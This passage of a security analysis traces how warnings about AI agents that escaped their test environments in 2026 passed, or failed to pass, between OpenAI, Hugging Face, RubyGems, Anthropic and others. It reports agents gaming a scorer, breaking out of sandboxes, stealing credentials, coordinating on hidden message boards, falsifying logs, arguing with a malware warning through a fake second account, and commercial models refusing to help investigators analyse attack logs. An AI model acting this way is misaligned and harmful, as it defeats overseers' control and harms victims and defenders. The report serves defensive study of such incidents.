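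Real defenders lie somewhere between independent and fully linked, and even a slight link matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all five use a product with a flaw that lets the AI in. Its chance of getting all five assets is then about 1%, thousands of times higher than without the flaw. When the AI needs only one asset, the flaw raises its chance without a shared alarm only from 44.3% to 44.8%. The shared product helps the AI in both cases because the flaw adds to the weaknesses each defender already had.

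The classic test of how often separate organisations make the same mistake comes from software. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote their own version of the same program without talking to one another. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independent programs would have. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Still, having three programs vote on each answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

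A similar problem may affect defenders who use AI to watch their networks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Five firms that buy monitoring from five AI vendors may therefore have fewer than five separate chances of noticing an intruder. None of this evidence comes from security teams facing a misaligned AI, so it doesn't show how strongly real defenders' failures are correlated, but it is enough reason not to rely on the figure of 1.5 in a million.

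*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) recommends distinguishing between harm that spreads from one system to another and simultaneous failures with a common cause. This distinction also affects whether a shared alarm helps. If an AI uses a shared flaw against all five defenders at once, a warning comes too late. If it attacks them one at a time, a shared flaw can help the defenders, because the first one to find it can tell the rest exactly what to fix. Similarly, within a single network in Spey and Rogozinski's model, a defender who has identified an intruder's tool can throw out every intruder using it.

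### After a success, a failure or a warning

The model also ends at the AI's first success, although a defender may notice the loss later and undo it. When OpenAI's security staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials in July 2026, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. If defenders reversed half of all successes before the AI could use them, and still locked it out afterwards, the AI's chance would fall from 44.3% to 24% without sharing, and from 30% to 15% with a perfect alarm. The realistic reduction depends on the asset, because a company can cancel a password in minutes but can't recall a copy of model weights.

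Failed attempts may instead raise the AI's chances, because it can learn from them. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* that the agents had been testing the site since May, two months before the main intrusion, with no evidence that they got in at that stage. OpenAI also found that its agents shared discoveries and built on one another's progress. Suppose losing to the laxest defender teaches the AI enough to double its chances against the other four. Without a shared alarm, its overall chance rises from 44.3% to 56.5%.

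A perfect alarm prevents that gain, since it leaves the AI no other defender to use the lesson on. But the AI can still learn from attempts that nobody notices. If it starts with *s* at 3% and *d* at 7%, and learns enough from unnoticed failures to double *s*, its chance against that defender rises from 30% to 46%. Under a perfect alarm, its overall chance would also be 46%.

Defenders can learn as well. A warning that doesn't stop the AI may still lead people to change passwords or watch their networks more closely. If the first detection led the other four defenders to halve the AI's chances against them, its overall chance would be 37.4%. This provides about half the benefit of a perfect alarm without requiring anyone to stop the AI everywhere.

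A shared alarm helps less if defenders fix only the weakness it describes. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes a cycle in which defenders fix the weakness attackers last used and the attackers move on to the next easiest one. When British banks began asking for PINs, card fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the physical card rose steeply. AI agents can go through the same cycle in days. OpenAI closed the routes its agents had been using on 5 and 6 July 2026, and by 8 July they had started to find another way out.

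## Tracing one warning between companies: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The agents that found another way out on 8 July went on to break into the software hub Hugging Face. They were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they wanted power. But Hugging Face and OpenAI both published dated accounts, so this is the best case for studying how a warning about an AI intruder passes between defenders. To trace a warning, an assessor has to find out who noticed something, whom they told, and what those people then did differently. In this case, warnings usually failed at the last step, which is easy to overlook.

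### What the agents were after

OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can find flaws in software and use them to break in. It had switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat rather than give up.

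Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the message board after the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, although agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

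Hugging Face believes the agents came to steal the test's solutions, according to its summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fake a pass.

This investigation had limits. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of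 the transcripts, in small ways, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own detection and response, so most of the dates that follow come from the two companies. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

### Who knew what, and when

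| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people had yet to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The people who will lead the July response do not know what this means |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop | How far the agents will go |
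| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuilds it, tells the software's maker, JFrog, about a flaw, and resumes testing | The response leaders still do not grasp that agents are working together |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off | Hugging Face does not know whose agents they are, and OpenAI does not know about the intrusion |
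| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | Which model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruder reached its data | That the intruder was its own |
| 19 July | A separate alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test runs | That the alert has anything to do with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies find that they hold the same stolen credentials | How many other services the agents used |
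| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | The same |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) relies on a talk that OpenAI gave in August and dates the customer enquiry to 16 July. The later technical report dates it to 17 July. Either way, the two companies were in touch several days before they made the connection.

### Warnings that went nowhere inside OpenAI

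The first failures involved only one company. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had detected the activity and knew that it came from their own agents and which test the agents were taking. They also knew that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. They could have stopped the run but decided that they didn't need to. The alert may have seemed less serious than it was because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce something that looks like hacking.

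A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, which supplied them with software packages. This time the responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, reported the flaw to JFrog. Testing resumed the next day. Rebuilding the server had erased the message board, but OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when a board existed. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

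OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of this to knowledge not reaching the right people. The leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. Both groups had the same employer, as the intruder's dilemma assumes, but that didn't help much.

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers 14 days after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI has since conceded that it could have reacted sooner, Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The company also believes that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but the company is judging with hindsight, and a page only alerts people to a problem. The people who investigated the 27 June alert let the run continue.

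### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents ran their first command on one of Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of servers that a company manages together. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access.

Several layers of Hugging Face's monitoring produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get the priority they needed and nobody put them together in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's later report by the technology company noze. About 44% of the agents' recorded actions fell on the Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which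 suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

Hugging Face eventually caught the intruder by connecting these signals, with help from an AI system that sorts real alerts from noise. This only partly supports the intruder's dilemma, because the agents already had administrator-level access by then.

### Why the public notice did not identify the source

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that AI agents ran from start to finish, and advises users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. This was sensible advice for anyone who might be a victim.

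Only OpenAI could switch the agents off, but the notice included nothing it could look up in its own records, such as an account name, a server address or part of a stolen credential. Hugging Face had good reason not to publish live credentials, which any criminal could have read. But without a detail of this kind, a reader at OpenAI had only a general description of AI agents hacking a company, which could have fitted many systems.

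Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. In its notice, it suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the model was an unreleased one that its developer was testing for safety.

So OpenAI read the notice as a customer would, and asked whether the intruder had touched its data. It acted on the warning, but only to protect itself as a possible victim. The warning failed by the standard of propagation used here, because it left the agents running. Press coverage didn't identify the intruder's owner either. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the intruder only as an AI agent framework.

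### How a shared indicator did

OpenAI found the connection through a separate investigation. On 19 July its monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own network. Staff traced the activity to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", where the agents had been keeping stolen material. On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them.

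Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, because the intruder in its own systems had taken them. It added that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. Willison picks out this exchange as the best detail in the whole story. OpenAI found out that it was responsible by asking Hugging Face for a favour while dealing with what it thought was its own incident.

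A credential is a good indicator because comparing one takes almost no judgement. Two companies can see that a string of characters matches even if they have completely different ideas about what happened to them. OpenAI still concluded from the credentials only that the two investigations might concern the same incident. The server name and the storage account made the case much stronger.

Much of this was luck. OpenAI was looking through the storage account only because agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI. If they had stopped on 13 July, the alert of 19 July would not have happened, and the match might have taken much longer. The agents had also used the same storage account against both companies, while a more careful intruder could have used a separate account for each. According to noze, the agents had encoded most of the stolen secrets, so a simple search of Hugging Face's logs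 recovered only a quarter of them.

The match could probably also have come sooner. OpenAI's report does not give the date Hugging Face found the server name, but the intrusion had ended by 13 July, so the name was presumably already in the evidence when OpenAI got in touch on 17 July. If the companies had compared technical details that day, they might have made the connection three days earlier than they did, and two days before the worst of the damage at OpenAI.

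### How long each step took

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert, 27 June | First command on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | 14 days |
| First command on Hugging Face's servers | Last recorded action there, 13 July | 46 hours |
| Last recorded action | Public notice, 16 July | About 3 days |
| Public notice | Matching credentials, 20 July | About 4 days |
| Last recorded action | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs, 19 July | 6 days and 3 hours |
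| Matching credentials | OpenAI's public disclosure, 21 July | 1 day |

It therefore took about a week after the intrusion ended to identify who was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites Reuters reporting that agrees with this timing.

Shutting the model down took longer still. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and blocked the test completely the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all remaining training and use of the main model. On 29 July, it shut down a saved version it had missed. So even a developer that knows which model is responsible and wants to switch it off may need more than a week to find every copy on its own systems.

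The earlier calculation allowed 72 hours for a warning, which now looks too optimistic. The public notice stopped nothing, and the agents kept running for about 147 hours after their last recorded action at Hugging Face. With 147 hours instead, *q* falls to about 0.08 and the AI's chance against the five imaginary defenders rises from 40.6% to 42.2%, nearly what it would be if the defenders shared nothing. Even this overstates the warning's effect, because OpenAI stopped the runs in response to its own alert.

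### What the agents did in the gap

Between 13 and 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network. The people who could have stopped them did not yet know that the agents had broken into another company, so testing went on as usual.

On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. It included a signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for using it, which the new agents used to regain administrator access. These leftover tools were enough for a different model to carry on without a direct handoff or the dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warned about.

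The alert went off at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time the agents did some of their most serious damage. By 14:43 they had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored them, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 16:48 they had created a new administrator account. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behaviour. Staff who cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false should pause the activity.

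Outside OpenAI, the delay seems to have done little harm. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. This was fortunate, because another six or seven days would have been enough time for about eleven consecutive intrusions as fast as the one at Hugging Face.

### The defenders on the edges

Several other organisations had information about the intrusion. The most useful may have been held by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. This customer had put a tool online that let anybody run code without logging in. The agents took it over on 9 July and used it as their base for attacking Hugging Face. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, who told Reuters that the intruder had not compromised Modal's own platform. That is probably why Modal, whose business is running other people's code,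 had little to notice.

Hugging Face later retrieved some of the agents' logs from this tool while fighting off the intrusion. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face based its detailed reconstruction of the attack on those logs, so the fullest record of what had happened to it was stored on somebody else's system.

Organization 1 was in a similar position. The agents used credentials that had already leaked onto the internet to access a customer's account there. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the service itself, and reports no warning from the service or the account's owner. But the files in that account eventually connected the two investigations.

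The agents had used four accounts on four outside services in all, and on 28 July OpenAI was still notifying service owners. OpenAI did not name the services, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Their other customers therefore could not know whether to check their own accounts.

In this timeline, OpenAI sent only one warning to another company before the attack on Hugging Face. It told JFrog about a specific flaw in JFrog's software, which JFrog could fix, but it could not have helped Hugging Face prepare. The agents soon found other flaws in the same software anyway.

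A commercial threat-intelligence service was also collecting evidence, as it describes in SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026). Its automatic monitoring catalogued 544 files that the agents had uploaded to two public repositories over more than eight hours on 11 and 12 July, including the agents' own tools and some of what they had stolen. Evidence of the attack was therefore public during its busiest period, but a catalogue of files cannot help a victim until somebody recognises what they are and passes them on.

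Hugging Face had also told law enforcement by 16 July. In OpenAI's account, law enforcement played no part in how the companies made the match, but its involvement could still have mattered if the source had been less cooperative than OpenAI. Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, and asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under American computer-crime law. A company that expects charges may be slower to tell its victim, so the one day between the match and OpenAI's disclosure may not be typical.

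### AI models that refused to help the victim

After Hugging Face contained the intrusion, its staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyze. They first sent the logs to leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

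Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the logs had to leave the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the intruding agents' safeguards, so for a while they had fewer restrictions than the people investigating them.

Hugging Face does not give the length of the delay, so it is hard to know whether the refusals held up attribution. They came after the detection, and a faster analysis would still have needed another company's records for comparison. But they slowed the work of turning raw logs into indicators, which a defender must do before it can share them. The defender used open-weight models instead, which the earlier sections treated mainly as a danger.

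OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence and invited other defenders to apply. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. It could get one ready at short notice because it already had the staff and hardware to run a large model. A hospital or small water company would probably have to arrange the staff and hardware in advance, or find somebody willing to do the analysis.

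## Finding where warnings stopped: other AI agent incidents of 2026

Hugging Face cut off its intruder within two days and disclosed the intrusion three days later. Few of the other organisations that AI agents broke into or misused in 2026 did as well. Some saw something odd and took it for ordinary spam. Others knew nothing until a developer wrote to them, in one case twelve weeks after the event. These agents were also working on tests or training tasks, and nothing suggests that they were seeking power. In the table, attribution is the point at which somebody first connected the activity with a particular developer's model, whether or not they announced it.

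| Incident | Who noticed, and when | Whom they told | When attribution came | Where the warning stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May–June | RubyGems staff, 11–12 May | The public, 12 May | 11 September, from outside researchers | Nobody knew whose agents they were |
| German wiki, May–July | A moderator, 2 June | No known warning | 4 September in public; earlier inside OpenAI | With the moderator, then inside OpenAI |
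| Wikimedia sites, from May | Wikimedia, once it searched | The public, 5 October | During the search | Nobody had looked |
| PyPI, between April and July | PyPI's automatic checks, within about an hour | No known warning | 23–24 July, from Anthropic | Nobody knew who had uploaded the package |
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic models, from January | Anthropic, 23–24 July; a fourth case in August | Irregular and the victims, 27 July; the public, 30 July | When Anthropic found them | It got through, after months when nobody noticed |
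| Irregular's tests of OpenAI and Meta models | The companies involved, by 5 August | The public, by 5 August | By 5 August | It got through |
| Irregular's tests of a Google model, May | Google, by July | The public, 18 September, after a newspaper asked | By July | Inside Google |
| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | An outsider, during the tests; then AISI | The code's maintainers; the public, 4 August | By 4 August | It got through |
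| Australian Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | By 12 August | Inside OpenAI for a month, then in an inbox |
| Philadelphia police tip, 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | The police, 7 October | 28 September | The site had filed the tip as spam |

Warnings failed for different reasons. RubyGems staff saw the activity and raised the alarm, but could not tell whose AI was behind it. Google knew whose AI it was but kept quiet. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, some organisations that could have searched their own records for similar activity took months to do so. Distinguishing these failures is useful because requiring developers to report faster does not help when nobody has traced an attack to a developer.

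### Seen but not attributed

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download free code written in Ruby. AI agents began uploading malicious packages there on 5 May and added more than 2,000 over 11 and 12 May, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. The article's headline is wrong that RubyGems identified the agents. Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team announced the attack on 12 May, while staff were still dealing with it. The registry closed new sign-ups for four days and removed more than 500 packages, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*.

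The response was quick and public, but people mistook the attack for spam. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* quotes a board member of Ruby Central, the nonprofit that runs the registry, who called the attack a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". RubyGems could protect itself for a while without knowing more, but only OpenAI could have stopped the agents at the source. When RubyGems reopened sign-ups, the agents published another 88 packages, the last of them on 18 June.

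There were clues from the start, since hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or gave it as their author. Public lists of malicious software included some of them. Strobes' *MAL-2026-8174* (2026), dated 7 July, covers a package called oaidx6135652, and OffSeq's *Malicious code in agentoaitestabc123 (RubyGems)* covers another. These lists do spread warnings, because security software anywhere can block a listed file, but they don't help anyone find out who is uploading the files. The "oai" label is weak evidence of that, because anyone can put it in a package's name or author field.

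The Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit research group, made the connection on 11 September. It had published its findings about a German wiki a week earlier, so it had a second set of evidence to compare with that from RubyGems. The agents on RubyGems had gone after 49 of the same files as the agents on the wiki and retrieved them in the same ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this overlap more convincing than the names, because OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. OpenAI later confirmed the RubyGems activity too, 122 days after Mensfeld's announcement. As with Hugging Face, making the connection required comparing evidence from two victims, and RubyGems had only its own.

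On 12 May some agents went beyond spam and tried to steal users' keys through a flaw in RubyGems that its staff did not discover until July. RubyGems has found no sign that anyone succeeded, though the researchers could not rule it out. A fuller investigation in May might have led to a fix two months sooner. It is less clear that asking OpenAI about the attack promptly would have prevented the later incidents, because OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June.

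The German wiki, DSEWiki, was a dormant site for software developers when agents began posting there on 24 May, sharing answers to timed research tasks with one another. A single moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in one week. They worked out that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

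eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reported that Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits and the researchers about 17,000. Some of the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher". The moderator could hardly have relied on those names, since spammers routinely use false ones and a dormant wiki is unlikely to have anyone to trace internet addresses.

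Sometimes a local response is enough, and identifying the attacker can wait. During a hacking test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main registry for Python code. PyPI's automatic checks led to its removal in about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The removal protected everyone who had not yet downloaded the package, much as a shared warning would. But 15 real systems had already run it, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's systems, and removing the package did nothing to stop this. On 27 July, Anthropic first tried to contact the companies its models had broken into.

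A stranger's warning also worked during tests that AISI ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI deliberately gave AI agents internet access while they attempted two hacking challenges. It counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts (AISI report, quoted in Willison, 2026). Most involved Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and an outsider publicly warned that the code was malware. The agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and support the denial. As far as AISI knows, none of the attempts succeeded.

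In that case the warning reached the people who needed it because they and the outsider were reading the same web page. The agent's reply is a bad sign for other warnings, because an AI that sees a warning can dispute it and may be able to produce witnesses. The earlier calculations leave this out. They assume the AI can influence *q*, the chance that a detection stops it elsewhere, only by moving faster.

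### Attributed but not disclosed

OpenAI had access to its records of its agents' work, but RubyGems did not. Willison thinks that either OpenAI still could not find the RubyGems attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it had found the attack and chosen not to tell RubyGems. The Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them. It is unclear which explanation is right.

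The agents' activity on the wiki dropped to zero on 22 June, and Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut them down. If so, somebody at the company knew enough to intervene more than ten weeks before the public heard anything. Willison also quotes Reuters' anonymous sources, who say that OpenAI officials learned of the incident later, some weeks before 4 September, and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The two accounts could both be true, because staff who stop a misbehaving run don't always tell others why. News of the message board that one OpenAI team saw in May hadn't spread far either. The agents made a last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July, so whatever happened in June hadn't cut off their access to the wiki. It seems safest to conclude that OpenAI knew by August and possibly in June.

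Four people told Reuters that efforts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison describes that denial as quite narrow, but also thinks a cover-up would have made no sense because the evidence was on dozens of public websites. OpenAI's first response to the researchers was that it could not comment on a report it had not reviewed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

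Google's silence is easier to date. It concerns incidents involving Irregular, a contractor that builds closed environments in which AI developers test their models' hacking ability. Setup errors left some of these environments open to the internet, and models from four developers used that access to attack real companies. Anthropic reported its cases on 30 July, and OpenAI had reported its own by 5 August. Meta confirmed one case that day, when the news site The Information had the story. Google knew in July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, but confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. Google's explanation was that the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

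Google may be right about the harm, and its silence probably did other developers little harm, because Irregular's errors had been public since the summer. But Google judged the incidents by their effect on three victims, and much of the value of a disclosure is to people who have the same problem and haven't found it yet.

That value could have been large in Irregular's case. The contractor's errors exposed four developers with otherwise separate security teams, a real example of the shared flaws discussed earlier, so one detection could have protected all four. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the same accident, in which a test's imaginary target happened to have the same name as a real website. The earliest known case in these environments dates from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If anybody had noticed it then and told Irregular, the contractor could have closed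 the opening before the attacks of April and May.

Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about the open connection until late July, even though testing firms can see their own test runs in detail. Anthropic concedes that both could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April and identifies outside testing as the main thing the drive missed.

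The Australian Medicare breach involved delays at both ends, and documents tabled in parliament settle most of the dates. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Accounts date this to 18 or 19 June depending on the time zone they use. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts it at around four or five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

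OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff read the email the following afternoon, during a daily check. After the weekend they started testing the reported flaw, and they confirmed it on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office did not hear until nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a summary of press reports.

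The agency asked its first questions 96 days after the breach. OpenAI took about 55 days to find the breach, then waited another 29 before telling anyone in Australia. The remaining 12 days passed after the email arrived. OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a full account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

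Early disclosures can get things wrong. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. But the victims mainly needed to know that someone had been in their systems, and the July account was correct about that.

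### Disclosed but not searched for

When OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had escaped from a closed test, other developers knew to look for test runs that had internet access when they should have had none. Hugging Face's notice five days earlier had given them nothing that definite to look for. Anthropic began going through its records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. Neither of the two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

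This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer's warning changing what another did, and the change took two days. The warning came too late to prevent the three incidents, but Anthropic stopped tests that might have produced more.

The search was still incomplete because the AI agents Anthropic relied on to carry it out missed a set of transcripts that included the January case. Staff found the case in August only because they were collecting material for METR's planned independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and no further cases of similar severity turned up.

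An AI that searches for misbehaving AI can be misled by the reasoning it reads. Anthropic tested whether some new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the PyPI attack because they accepted Claude's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation.

Less serious cases continued to surface. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it and nobody had reason to ask where it came from. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, and told the police on 7 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia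 crime website* (2026).

The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. By then 81 days had passed, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of them. A strict reporting deadline could therefore have saved at most nine days.

The tip was one of several incidents on government websites that Anthropic made public on 9 October. In another, its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, according to New York Times reporting that Willison quotes. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, but did not name the agencies publicly. Withholding the names spares the agencies embarrassment, but it also makes it harder for others with similar websites to tell whether they should check their own.

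A disclosure can also be too narrow to help. AISI began its tests four days after OpenAI's announcement, using models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had described models breaking out of a closed environment, but AISI had opened the connection on purpose. Anyone at AISI who checked for the fault OpenAI described would have found nothing wrong.

Volunteers with no access to any developer's records did much of the remaining searching. The researchers who found the German wiki had started looking for AI agents on the internet because of the Hugging Face attack. They asked Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, what kinds of site agents might be able to write on, and its list included old wikis. Within hours of their report, other volunteers were finding more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a high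 school teacher's chemistry wiki where agents had made nearly 30 edits, and a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that recorded tens of thousands of their visits. A Reuters story carried by Euronext reported at least ten newly discovered sites. OpenAI replied that its own review had so far found nothing that matched the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, conducted its own search and published the results on 5 October. *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) lists unapproved edits (nearly all in testing areas), failed attempts to misuse a public note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests. The foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate.

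None of this had stood out, probably because bots already accounted for 65% of Wikimedia's most resource-intensive traffic in 2025. Wikimedia now thinks the agents may have helped cause a partial outage of a data service in May, which people would have noticed. OpenAI has not verified that link, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. If Wikimedia is right, it saw the damage five months before it found the likely source. The foundation also complains of how much effort the investigation took.

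### Incidents that nobody has found

The table contains only incidents that somebody found and made public, so it can't show how often detection fails. The victims it lists rarely worked out on their own what had happened to them. Only Wikimedia traced AI agents to their developer by itself, and it already knew whose agents to look for. The others heard from a developer or from outside researchers. More cases may come to light. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry in October that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, according to The Straits Times.

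If OpenAI published a list of every organisation that this review had found, an outsider could estimate how many it had missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked. In an invented example, the list has 100 names, and volunteers have found 12 affected sites without OpenAI's help, six of which are on the list. This would suggest that the review had caught about half of all cases, so the total would be roughly 200. The real total would probably be higher, because both searches are best at finding places where agents left readable text and would tend to miss the same places where they did not.

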